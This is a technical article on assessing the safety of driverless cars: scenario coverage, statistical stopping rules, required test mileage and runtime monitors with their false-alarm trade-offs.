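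De Gelder and colleagues point out that a type as broad as "driving on a motorway" would also give 100%. Software that detects nonexistent scenarios raises the figure too. The measures are therefore more useful for finding gaps than as a score. For example, vehicles two lanes away never had a main part in any scenario, so an assessor might ask whether the list needs another type.

Coverage also depends heavily on how finely the tester divides the scenarios. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues, 2023) analysed 1,104 hours of simulated driving. Coverage was 100% for combinations of road-layout features but only 26% with traffic, weather and light included, which left 3,702 combinations unseen. For example, heavy traffic never occurred together with a yield sign, because the three maps had only one such sign, on a small side road.

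More recent measures need less manual work. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) turns each traffic scene into a graph of who is following, beside or facing whom, and looks for 18 common patterns in it. The patterns accounted for 62% of the road users in its data. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) starts with short clips in which people have labelled the conflicts, such as a car turning across another's path. A model that handles both images and text learns from these labels and labels many more clips. A smaller network then learns to predict the labels from data that the car's perception software has already computed. The smaller network needs little enough computation to use across a large fleet, but it copies the larger model's mistakes. SCOUT's 95 types of conflict come from a study of human drivers, so they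 may omit conflicts that only a driverless car would get into.

### Why 100% of a database is not 100% of the road

Each of these percentages measures coverage of a list that somebody wrote or of recordings that somebody made. The German videos show cars and trucks at six motorway sites, so a set of scenarios could cover every second of them and still include no pedestrian.

De Gelder and colleagues distinguish coverage from completeness. Data are incomplete if they lack details about what happened. If the sensors failed to record a cyclist, analysing the database later will not reveal the omission. They also distinguish the operational design domain (ODD) from the conditions the car actually meets in service, and leave measuring the difference to future research. Whether testers have seen enough scenario types is a separate statistical question.

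High coverage doesn't guarantee that tests find faults. *M³-Test* cites research in which tests that activated more of a neural network's units did not reliably find more defects. It therefore evaluates test sets by the failures they expose.

### Checking the simulator

Most of these methods rely on simulation. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) reviews 86 papers on choosing scenarios and calls a faithful simulator "a challenge on its own". An inaccurate simulator can make a car look safer or more dangerous than it is.

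The car's movement is the easiest part of the simulation to check. Engineers can brake from the same speed on a real track and a simulated one with the same surface, then compare the stopping distances. To check the simulated sensors, they can recreate a recorded drive in the simulator and compare the perception software's output on the real and simulated data, including how far away it first detects a pedestrian and how often it loses track of them.

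A sensor model can have the right average error rate and still be wrong. Suppose the software misses a pedestrian in one camera frame out of ten, and the simulator draws each miss independently. Ten misses in a row would then happen once in ten billion ten-frame sequences. In reality, low sun or a dirty lens can spoil every frame for a second or more. A single missed frame rarely matters, because the tracking software usually bridges it, as Zhang and colleagues note, but a run of misses can cause a crash. Engineers therefore have to compare how long simulated and real misses last, as well as how often they occur. Some simulations leave out sensor errors entirely. Schallau and colleagues used exact positions from the simulator CARLA, which was fine for measuring coverage. A test with exact data can check how the car plans its path, but it could not have reproduced the changing classifications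 in Tempe.

Engineers can detect a wrong model of behaviour by comparing simulated with recorded traffic. Mühlenstädt and Bause compared 2,050 scenes from CARLA with 17,000 recorded in six American cities. In 8.2% of the real scenes but only 0.3% of the simulated ones, the vehicle ahead changed lanes at an intersection and exposed whatever was in front of it. Simple following appeared in 42.3% of the simulated scenes, compared with 31.8% of the real ones, and some ordinary speeds hardly occurred in simulation. Their own script generated the simulated traffic largely at random, so the mismatch reflects the script more than CARLA.

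Errors like these carry over directly into a crash estimate. In the importance-sampling example, if drivers really cut in hard once in 2,000 drives instead of once in 10,000, the true crash rate is five times the estimate, and running more simulated tests would not reveal the mistake.

Simulators that learn from recordings need another check. In a world model, a neural network generates how the scene develops, and it may produce something impossible. If a car vanishes, for example, the run could be counted as an avoided crash. *WM-Cov* (2026) measures coverage for these simulators by combining the share of categories reached with the share of pairs reached. One of its categories is validity, meaning whether a run's outcome can be used as evidence.

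Traffic models are hardest to check in dangerous moments. American drivers crash about 1.9 times per million miles, according to Feng and colleagues. At that rate, 40,000 km of recordings would have about a one in twenty chance of containing a crash. A model can match such data closely and still be wrong about what people do in the last second before a collision. Near misses are more common, so engineers can compare simulated ones with recorded ones. They can also stage some dangerous situations on a track with dummies. If the real car brakes later than the simulated one, they need to correct the simulator and repeat the tests that relied on it.

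## Estimating how much has not been seen

The recordings in a database provide some evidence about the situations it lacks, although nobody can count those directly. If new types of situation keep turning up, more are probably still to come. If the last million kilometres brought nothing new, any type still missing is probably rare.

### A stopping rule from sticker albums

*Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) proposes a rule for when to stop collecting data. The rule is based on the coupon collector's problem, which is to work out how many stickers somebody has to buy, one at a time and at random, to complete an album. Each scenario type corresponds to a place in the album, and each recorded scenario corresponds to a sticker.

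1. The team sorts its recorded scenarios into types and works out how often each type occurs.
2. It adds an imaginary type that the recordings missed, gives it a probability p, and scales the other probabilities down so that they still add up to 1.
3. A computer draws types at random from this list until every type has come up at least once, and notes how many draws that took. It repeats this many times.
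4. The team finds S, the number of draws that was enough in 95% of the repetitions.
5. If the team has recorded more than S scenarios without meeting a new type, it stops. Otherwise it keeps recording.

If a hidden type had probability p or higher, a random sample of that size would very probably have contained it. The 95% describes how reliably the method would catch such a type, not the probability that the list is complete.

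When the imaginary type is much rarer than all the others, the computer spends most of its draws waiting for it, and a short calculation can replace the simulation. The chance of missing the type in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

Hauer and colleagues ran the simulation on four lists of scenario types.

| Probability of the hidden type | Formula | Motorway, 15 types | Motorway, 45 types | City, 6 types | City, 30 types |
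|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 2,991 | 3,001 | 3,063 | 46,007 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 29,966 | 30,312 | 29,988 | 47,876 |
| 0.00001 | 299,572 | 332,544 | 333,595 | 299,330 | 299,600 |

Most of the results are close to 3/p. The two motorway results in the last row are about 11% too high. The other motorway types can't explain the excess because they are at least 300 times more common than the hidden one, so it probably comes from the simulation itself. The list of 30 city types needs far more samples in the first row because half of its types have probabilities between 0.0001 and 0.0005. The computer has to keep sampling until all of those appear too, although the team already knows about them.

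Only the list of six city types comes from real driving, and researchers defined those types by hand before sorting the data. Hauer and colleagues made up the other three lists and acknowledge that these could be far from reality. The team also has to choose p and the 95% level, and Hauer and colleagues say suitable values are hard to choose in advance. The choice of p matters a great deal for a large fleet. If each scenario covers half a kilometre, 8,000 taxis each driving 200 km a day would meet a type with probability 0.00001 about 32 times a day.

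Hauer and colleagues concluded that the number of known types doesn't seem to affect the result. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) disagreed in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, after testing the rule on drone recordings of German motorways. They used a neural network to sort the scenarios into 64, 128 or 253 categories. For p = 0.001, the number of samples needed rose from 3,853 with 64 categories to 35,773 with 253. But for p = 0.00001, it was about 300,000 with all three sets of categories. The number of categories matters because sorting scenarios more finely produces rarer categories.

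The team's choice of how many categories to use therefore determines whether it has enough data. Under the rule, the 9,841 scenarios the network learned from are more than enough for 64 categories but far too few for 253. Roßberg and colleagues found no reliable way to choose the right number of categories. The frequencies in their data also differ from those in real traffic, because they balanced the data so that lane changes to the left, lane changes to the right and staying in lane were about equally common.

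### Many rare types together

Hauer's rule limits how common any single missing type can be. It doesn't limit how common the missing types are together.

Suppose that 99% of traffic consists of familiar types, and the other 1% consists of 10,000 rare types, each with a probability of one in a million. A team collects 300,000 samples. By the 3/p formula, it can be 95% confident of having seen any particular type with a probability of at least one in 100,000. That is correct, but it doesn't cover the rare types, which are each ten times rarer than this limit. Each occurs only 0.3 times on average in the sample, so about 7,408 of the 10,000 don't occur. Together, these missing types make up 0.74% of future traffic, or about one scenario in 135. The fleet of 8,000 taxis would meet one of them about 24,000 times a day.

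If the team followed the whole procedure, it would notice that something was wrong. The sample would contain about 2,592 of the rare types, and a simulation that included them would require about three million samples. But the team would still not know what share of traffic it had not yet seen.

The Good-Turing estimate gives that share directly:

probability that the next sample is of a new type ≈ number of types that occurred exactly once / number of samples

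In the example, about 2,222 of the rare types occur exactly once. Dividing by the 300,000 samples gives 0.74%, which matches the true figure, and the team can calculate it without knowing how many types exist. If the team removed one sample at random, its type would be missing from the rest only if it had occurred exactly once. The share of such samples therefore estimates how often one more sample would be of a type not yet seen.

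I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed the idea while trying to break the Enigma cipher in the Second World War, according to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022). The estimate is fairly precise in large samples. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case mean squared error at about 0.61/n, so with 300,000 samples the typical error is at most 0.14 percentage points.

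Like Hauer's rule, the estimate depends on how finely the team sorts its data. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows this with wearable sensors that recognise what a person is doing. Its public dataset has 14 activities, such as walking, which become 78 states when also divided by sensor tilt and movement intensity. The measured probability of being in a state with too few examples rose as the data were divided more finely. With a still finer division, states with fewer than five examples made up about 95% of the total. Merging states hides this problem. For example, a driving team that files the roadworker and the pedestrian at the stop sign under "person near sign" would count one familiar type, although the car has to distinguish two.

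Teams also tend to recalculate the estimate as data come in and stop testing as soon as it looks low enough. Because the estimate fluctuates, it will sometimes be low by chance, so teams that do this are more likely to stop too early. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) provides an upper limit that stays valid however often the team checks it. The limit covers only unseen kinds of failure, so a new situation that the system handles well doesn't count towards it.

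The method can be explained with an imaginary gambler who bets, before each test, that no new kind of failure will appear. As long as the true chance of a new kind of failure is above some value, say 1%, the bets are at best fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the original stake by 20. If the stake grows that much, the team can conclude with 95% confidence that the chance of a new kind of failure has fallen below 1%. The argument works because that chance can only fall as the list of known failures grows.

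Li and colleagues tried the method on records of AI coding agents. They needed an average of 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. A car would need a far lower limit and therefore far more data.

None of these estimates reflects how dangerous a situation is. A harmless type of roadside advertisement counts as much as a type of junction where the car drives into oncoming traffic. Pal and colleagues suggest weighting each state by its risk, but it's hard to assign a risk to a situation nobody has thought of. Li and colleagues point out that if an event can be arbitrarily rare and its harm has no upper limit, no amount of sampling can establish an upper limit on the expected harm.

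### Koopman's heavy tail

The number of rare types also determines whether fixing problems makes a car safer. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) compares two imaginary cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles.

One car has 100 possible surprises, each occurring once in 100 million miles. After a billion test miles, the developers have seen each surprise about ten times and, with luck, fixed them all. The other car has 100,000 possible surprises, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. After a billion test miles, the developers have seen about 1,000 surprises, nearly all different, or 1% of the total. Fixing them all would raise the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

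Koopman calls the second case a heavy tail because so much of the probability lies in rare events. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, he warned that such a tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety just by driving the cars and fixing the failures that appear. The cars would also need to detect surprises and stay safe when they occur.

His numbers show what a heavy tail would do, but they don't show that real traffic has one. The slide that introduces the idea has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". Developers can look for evidence in their own records, because the two cars soon produce different patterns. The table shows the chance that the next surprise will be of a type the developers haven't seen.

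| Miles driven | Surprises so far | 100 possible types | 100,000 possible types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10 | 90% | 99.99% |
| 100 million | 100 | 37% | 99.9% |
| 300 million | 300 | 5% | 99.7% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 0.005% | 99% |

After 10 million miles, the developers can't tell which of the two cars they have. After 100 million they can, because one car keeps meeting the same surprises and the other rarely meets the same one twice.

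If the tail were light, the developers would therefore see known types repeat. New types would become steadily rarer as the cars drove further, and each round of repairs would clearly lengthen the distance between surprises. A second fleet on similar roads would find mostly the same types as the first. If the rate of new types fell at first and then levelled off, the developers would have found the common surprises and reached a heavy tail. They have to record every encounter with a known type, including those that the repaired car now handles well, or the repeats will be missing from the data.

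Even strong evidence of a light tail can miss a large number of very rare surprises that are dangerous in total. Suppose the car with 100 types of surprise could also meet 100,000 other types, each once in 10 trillion miles. Together these would occur about once in 100 million miles, so a billion test miles would contain only about ten of them, among a thousand surprises of the familiar types. If each occurrence killed somebody, the rare types alone would give the car nearly the same death rate per mile as American drivers.

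### Counting surprises

In *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020), Koopman proposed that developers track how often surprises occur. He defines a surprise as a gap in the requirements or something in the surroundings that the developers didn't know about. A programming error in a function they had specified correctly doesn't count, because ordinary testing can deal with it. Disengagements, when a human driver takes over or the system gives up control, are useful raw data, but somebody has to investigate each one to find out whether it was a surprise.

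The idea comes from software reliability growth models. For decades, engineers have used these models to predict how many bugs remain, based on how fast they are finding them. If a system meets an unexpected situation every hour during testing, it will probably meet them about as often after release. A rising rate can mean that the software has got worse or that its environment has changed.

The 3/p calculation also applies here. If a team drives for 100,000 hours without a surprise, it can be 95% confident that surprises occur less than once in about 33,000 hours. At that rate, a fleet of 8,000 taxis, each working ten hours a day, could still encounter two surprises a day.

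Koopman adds the condition that the team must actively look for surprises, which includes investigating near misses and odd behaviour that did no harm. A team that ignores these will report a misleadingly low surprise rate, so the rate is a poor basis for managers' bonuses.

### 275 million miles

Developers can count deaths instead of situations. This covers every danger, including those nobody has imagined, but it requires driving a very long distance. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND.

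American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, or 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. If a driverless car had exactly that rate, its chance of driving n miles without a death would be (1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the car is no worse than a human, the developers need a distance at which this chance falls to 5%:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

This is the 3/p formula again, with a death in place of a hidden scenario type. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover the distance. The calculation assumes that nobody dies, and a single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because that precision requires observing about 96 deaths. Claims about less serious events take far fewer miles to support.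 Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so about four million miles without one would support the same claim about injuries.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't demonstrate safety by test driving alone. Fleets were tiny then, and Google's had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. The roughly 8,000 driverless taxis in service in 2025 would cover 275 million miles in about nine months if each drove 200 km a day. But driving that distance is not enough to show whether a given car is safe.

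*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Chambers, 2025), a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, includes an exchange about the RAND calculation. Derek Jones called the calculation silly because it assumed only 100 cars. He calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would cover even 8.8 billion miles in just 14 years. Lorenzo Strigini, who studies software reliability, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass operation in the first place, not whether a car has proved safe after years on the road. He compared this decision with approving a new type of airliner. Most types turn out to have low accident rates, but a regulator has to decide beforehand whether a new type is one of the rare bad ones.

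Jones's larger fleet illustrates why Strigini is right. If collecting the evidence takes 100,000 cars, the public has already taken most of the risk by the time the evidence is available.

The total for all fleets also combines different companies, cities and versions of the software, so it doesn't show that any one car has met the standard. The human figure covers motorcycles, lorries and every kind of road, while a driverless taxi may drive only on city streets in good weather. A fair comparison needs the human death rate for the same kind of driving, and if that rate is lower, the car has to drive further to show that it meets the standard.

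### What prior evidence can add

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses only the miles driven as evidence, but developers analyse and test a car thoroughly before it carries anyone. Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues (2020) included the evidence from that analysis and testing in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*.

They used Bayesian inference, in which an assessor starts with a prior, which gives a probability for every possible death rate, and updates it as the car drives. But nobody has a well-founded opinion on, say, the probability that the rate lies between one and two deaths per billion miles, so the assessor has to invent such details. These can strongly affect the result when there are few or no deaths.

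In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what she can defend, such as being 90% confident that the car meets its design goal. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the car after the test miles.

In the main example, the goal is a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, and the claim to prove is only that the car is no worse than they are. If no deaths occur, the worst prior allows two possibilities: the car just meets its goal, or it is very slightly worse than a human. Confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 that it meets the goal. The claim needs 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, so the driving has to multiply the odds by 19/9, which is about 2.1. A car that meets its goal is more likely to drive n miles without a death, so those miles multiply the odds by about e^((p − g)n), where p is the human rate and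 g is the goal. Therefore

n = ln(odds needed / odds before driving) / (p − g)

This gives 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND figure. If the assessor is only 10% confident at the start, the odds have to grow by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles. The two methods agree when the assessor starts at about 50% confidence, and an assessor who starts at 95% needs no test miles.

The shorter distance therefore comes entirely from the initial confidence, which the assessor has to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest relying on simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify these by conventional methods if the subsystems contain no learned components. Simulation and the record of similar systems would also help.

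That is a reasonable basis for a machine whose dangers are well understood. For a driverless taxi, 90% confidence in a hundredfold improvement on human drivers seems very hard to defend. A safe stop helps only if an onboard system detects the need to stop, and the requirements for that may be incomplete too. The method is useful mainly because assessors have to state their confidence as a number that others can challenge.

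Conservative Bayesian inference is also strict when deaths occur. Suppose 43 people die, and the company wants to show a fatality rate 20% lower than that of human drivers. Classical statistics requires about 5 billion miles, while the conservative method requires about 79 billion, even with 90% initial confidence. Under this method, no amount of driving can support a claim that the car is safer than its design goal, because the assessor never stated any belief about rates below that goal.

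### Four assumptions behind the numbers

All these calculations assume that the samples are independent, that neither the world nor the system changes, and that somebody notices when something new happens.

Driving data are rarely independent. Scenes from one drive share the weather, the streets and often the same surrounding cars. If 300,000 scenarios come from 3,000 drives, and the scenes within each drive are so alike that they amount to one sample, the team can rule out only types that occur on at least one drive in 1,000. Counting every scenario as independent would wrongly give a limit 100 times lower. Collecting more data of the same kind may not help. Hauer and colleagues warn that recordings from flat country are unlikely to reveal what happens in the mountains. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) similarly note that some failures are "neither random nor independent". For example, a power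 cut can leave many taxis facing dead traffic lights, and Koopman notes that they may all need a remote assistant at once.

Conditions in service can also differ from those in testing. Li and colleagues can correct for this if the difference is known. If night drives make up 10% of the tests but 30% of the service, each new failure at night counts three times. The correction can't account for conditions that the tests left out, or for a new kind of vehicle that appears next year.

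Most of a list of scenario types remains useful after a software update, because the list describes traffic rather than the car. A record of miles driven without a death is evidence about the version of the car that drove them, so it may not apply after an update. Chambers argues that changing one line of code or one value in a neural network invalidates any claim based on past operation. That is too strict, since some changes clearly have nothing to do with safety, but developers still need to justify applying the earlier record to the updated car.

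Zhao and colleagues calculated how many more miles a car must drive after a change, depending on how confident the assessor is that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support the claim. The new version needs no further miles if the assessor is certain, 19 million if she is 99% confident, and about 170 million if she is 80% confident. The same figures apply when an unchanged car moves to a new city.

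Failure to notice something new is the hardest problem to detect, because it makes every estimate look better. The network that Roßberg and colleagues used assigns each scenario to the most similar of its existing categories. Once trained, it would assign even a scenario with a kangaroo on the motorway to one of them, without flagging it as new. Hauer and colleagues say their six city types have the same limitation, since sorting data into a fixed list of six can't reveal a seventh. A team that relies on such sorting could meet any stopping rule by collecting data for long enough, even if new kinds of scenario kept appearing.

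People therefore have to check some of the recordings, including those the software classifies as ordinary. Li and colleagues' method sends a random selection of sessions to a reliable judge and corrects the estimate for the mistakes found. The judge had to label only 896 sessions on average instead of 3,045, but the test needed 8,943 sessions in total to reach the same conclusion. This trade-off suits a fleet that records far more driving than its engineers could ever watch.

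## Detecting unforeseen situations during operation

However long a team samples traffic, its cars will meet situations that nobody tested, because, as Poddey and colleagues argued, nobody can fully describe an open context. Before release, engineers have to assume the worst about conditions such as road grip, but a car can measure some of these conditions while driving. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes moving part of the safety assessment into operation.

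Assessors still have to judge this arrangement before release. Detecting an unforeseen situation helps only if the car can then respond safely in time. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph) is 80 metres from an obstacle. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 25 metres to stop, so it has to start braking within 55 metres, or 2.75 seconds. Detection, decision and any brake delay must all fit into that time. A detector that waits for more evidence gives fewer false alarms but leaves less time to respond. Uber made the same trade-off in Tempe with its one-second delay.

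### Assumption monitors

An assumption monitor checks a condition that engineers have written down. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends a contract for each learned component that lists its assumptions, such as sensor quality, weather and maximum delay, and the properties its output should have while they hold. If an assumption fails, the component should report that its output is unknown or degraded, so that the rest of the software doesn't treat it as reliable. For example, a pedestrian detector's contract might list a clean lens as an assumption, and the car could slow down when a monitor finds dirt on the lens.

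Monitors that check assumptions during operation are fairly easy to verify because most compare a measurement with a limit. However, they cover only stated assumptions, and they may rely on the component they are meant to check. For example, a monitor for pedestrians away from crosswalks would not have raised an alarm before Uber's 2018 crash in Tempe, because the software never classified the woman the car hit as a pedestrian.

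Mauritz (2019), in *Engineering of Safe Autonomous Vehicles through Seamless Integration*, designed a monitor that separately checks whether a car's behaviour meets its requirements and whether the tests covered its current situation. During simulation, a program stores a simple description of each situation. On the road, it describes the current situation in the same terms and looks for a match. Mauritz tried the monitor on an industrial lane-change assistant, using recordings from German motorways.

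The monitor can flag an untested combination that nobody named in advance. But its results, like counts of scenario types, depend on how finely the descriptions divide situations.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection compares what the car senses with its training data. Koopman gives the example of a system trained on dry and wet roads. A damp road after rain lies between the two groups of data, and a frozen road lies far outside both. A common method fits a probability distribution to the neural network's internal representation of the training images. If a new image is very improbable under that distribution, the detector raises an alarm.

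Other detectors monitor prediction errors. The car predicts where nearby vehicles will go, and moments later it can compare the prediction with what they did. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) and *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) try to detect when these errors start to follow a different pattern. Both evaluate a detector by its worst-case average delay and by the average time between false alarms in familiar traffic. Allowing fewer false alarms usually means a longer delay.

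This method needs no list of unfamiliar situations, but it can react only after some predictions have gone wrong. That delay may be acceptable when a car enters a district where people drive differently, but not when a child runs into the road. The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a way to get earlier warnings on an autonomous ship by having software predict the ship's next state and check whether that state would be unfamiliar.

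An unfamiliar input, such as a new advertisement on a bus, may also be harmless, and a dangerous input may consist of familiar parts, as with the roadworker's sign. According to the review, these detectors are only one part of monitoring, which must also cover the sensors, the flow of data, and the model's speed and output.

### A simpler controller in reserve

In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller normally drives, and a simple one takes over when a monitor detects that the system is near a safety limit. Zheng and colleagues use a learned controller for normal driving and a formally verified one as the backup. The backup may be able only to brake in its lane, so engineers can prove far more about it than about the learned controller.

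The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still succeed. In the earlier example, if switching takes 0.3 seconds, the car travels 6 metres before it starts to brake and another 25 before it stops. The monitor must therefore switch at least 31 metres from the obstacle. If it switches much earlier, the car will often brake unnecessarily.

This approach handles incomplete requirements well because the monitor doesn't have to identify why the car is getting too close. Even if the learned controller misinterprets a situation that nobody imagined, the backup will still stop the car. But like the safe-distance formula, the monitor depends on correct measurements. If both controllers rely on perception software that has failed to detect the obstacle, neither will brake.

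Schneider and colleagues therefore recommend separate channels, the final one being a conventional "last layer of defense" that the car should hardly ever need. Volvo's own emergency braking, which Uber had disabled, might have served as such a layer in Tempe.

### Dynamic risk management

A fixed safety limit has to suit bad conditions, which makes a car too cautious in good ones. In dynamic risk management, the system keeps estimating how risky the current situation is and how well it can cope, then adjusts its behaviour. Schneider and colleagues suggest adjusting the values in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety this way. If a car established that its brakes and the road allowed harder braking, it could follow the vehicle ahead more closely until rain began.

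To estimate the risk, their institute built a Bayesian network that accounts for the road layout, light, weather, traffic rules and how road users affect each other. The car could also keep a larger margin when its perception is uncertain. They report that this uncertainty is often so high that the car would react too often, although combining estimates over time helps.

The adjustment can also be dangerous, because a car that overestimates the grip may shorten a gap it needs. Schneider and colleagues call it an open question whether safety measures for AI-based risk estimates can be as effective as those for conventional software. They present dynamic risk management as a vision with some working parts, and don't yet offer evidence that it reduces crashes.

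One of those parts lets cooperating machines exchange safety certificates. A baler, the machine that a tractor pulls to pack straw into bales, can control the tractor's speed and steering. Its maker doesn't know which tractor a farmer will use, so the two machines have to establish during operation whether they are safe together:

1. The baler's engineers analyse the hazards of the combination, such as unwanted acceleration.
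2. They turn causes outside the baler into demands on the tractor.
3. The tractor's engineers write a certificate stating which guarantees it can give under which conditions, and experts or an independent body check the argument behind it.
4. When the machines work together, the tractor determines which guarantees currently hold and sends them to the baler.
5. The baler compares them with its demands and, if necessary, sets a lower maximum speed.

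The machines evaluate only simple yes-or-no conditions, so engineers can develop this part with ordinary safety methods. But the certificates only allow a choice among variants that the engineers foresaw. If the hazard analysis missed a danger, the baler has no safety demand that covers it.

### Eleven false alarms for each true one

Novel hazards are rare, so even a good detector will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car meets one novel hazard per 10,000 km. Its detector catches 90% of them and gives one false alarm per 1,000 km. The table also applies these rates to 8,000 taxis that each drive 200 km a day.

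| | Per 100,000 km | Whole fleet, per day |
|---|---|---|
| Novel hazards | 10 | 160 |
| Detected | 9 | 144 |
| Missed | 1 | 16 |
| False alarms | 100 | 1,600 |

The detector misses one hazard in ten and raises about eleven false alarms for each true one. Each taxi has a false alarm only once in five days. But if every alarm makes the car stop, the fleet will stop more than 1,700 times a day, and some stops will be in fast traffic where the drivers behind don't expect them.

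If each alarm takes a remote worker two minutes, the alarms take about 58 hours of work a day, which would keep two or three people busy around the clock. This average load is small. A bigger worry is that workers who find nothing wrong eleven times out of twelve may start approving requests without checking them properly. Alarms may also arrive all at once.

Suppose the developers raise detection to 99%, but this also produces ten times as many false alarms. Each day, the fleet would then miss fewer than two hazards instead of 16, but it would have 16,000 false alarms. This could be a good trade-off if an alarm only makes the car slow down and leave more room, but it would be a terrible one if every alarm made the car stop.

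### What experiments have measured

One false alarm per 1,000 km is a demanding target. At 30 km/h, the car takes 33 hours to drive that far, and a monitor running at ten frames a second checks 1.2 million frames in that time.

Four experiments show how current monitors compare. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, used recordings of real driving to try to predict when a learned planner would choose a path that was far from the human driver's or led to a collision the human's path avoided. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) tested a last-resort braking monitor in simulations where something crosses the car's path. Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026), in *EvoEye*, used messages between the perception, prediction, planning and control modules of Baidu's Apollo driving software to predict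 its collisions in a simulator. *BATON* (2026) used data from real driving to predict changes of control between the driver and the car's automation.

| Monitor | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Advani and colleagues | 57% of planning failures | 3% of other frames |
| Corridor-based braking | 76% of avoidable collisions | 1.1% of trials without a collision |
| Cheng and colleagues | 30 to 38 percentage points more than the best earlier monitor | 5% of safe frames |
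| BATON, best models | 2% to 28%, depending on the type of change | One per hour |

The figures for Advani and colleagues are calculated from their failure rates, assuming the monitor flags the riskiest fifth of 5,119 frames. The four experiments count different things, so the monitors can't be ranked from the table, but all the monitors are far from the target. A false alarm rate of 5% of frames means three minutes of alarms in every hour of safe driving, though a monitor might do better in ordinary traffic than in scenarios chosen to test it. The models in *BATON* caught few changes of control, which need not involve any danger, even with 33 times as many false alarms per hour as in the illustration.

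Warning times also varied. Cheng and colleagues report a median of 4.2 seconds on the motorway and 2.8 seconds in town. The last-resort monitor gave its command on average 0.35 seconds before the impact that would have happened without braking. A car braking at 8 metres per second squared loses about 10 km/h in that time. Averages like these can make a monitor that catches only the easy cases look better than it is. *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) avoids this by counting every missed event as zero seconds of warning.

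Advani and colleagues also tested whether unfamiliar inputs predict failure. They measured the chance that a monitor gives a higher score to a random failure than to a random success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For planning failures, monitors based on unfamiliarity reached 0.500 with front-camera data and 0.526 with the planner's internal bird's-eye view. A monitor trained on examples of failure reached 0.844 with the planner's internal data, and another reached 0.900 with only the car's motion, driving command and planned path. Unfamiliarity was more useful for a system that maps lanes from camera images, where it reached up to 0.729.

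A monitor trained on past failures predicts similar ones well, but these results don't show how it would handle a failure unlike any in its training data. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs need no examples of failure, but they were almost useless for the planner. The experiment covers only two systems, and most of its failure measures compare the planned path with a human's, so it can't establish how well either kind of monitor would predict real crashes.

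Monitors also have to check the right part of the system. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) examined the simulated collisions of a learned driving system and found that the system had detected the other road user in 95.9% of them. A monitor that checked only for missed detections would have raised no alarm in nearly all of these crashes.

### When stopping is dangerous

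The usual response to an alarm is to seek a minimal risk condition. Stopping in an empty car park is nearly always safe, but stopping in the middle lane of a motorway or on a level crossing can be worse than driving on. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, has campaigned for a minimum standard for minimal risk conditions. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he discusses a car that pauses in a live lane to wait for help, where a human driver would not pause. He says its system arguably belongs in the class that relies on a person to take over.

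To pull over, the car may have to cross two lanes while relying on the same dirty sensor that caused the alarm. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, an investigation by the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that several companies design their cars to pull over if they lose contact with remote staff. It points out that this assumes the car can do so without guidance. Aurora (2026) told the senator that its driverless trucks must remain safe if nobody answers a request, for example by pulling off the freeway. Pulling off is easier where the road has a wide shoulder than on a narrow bridge.

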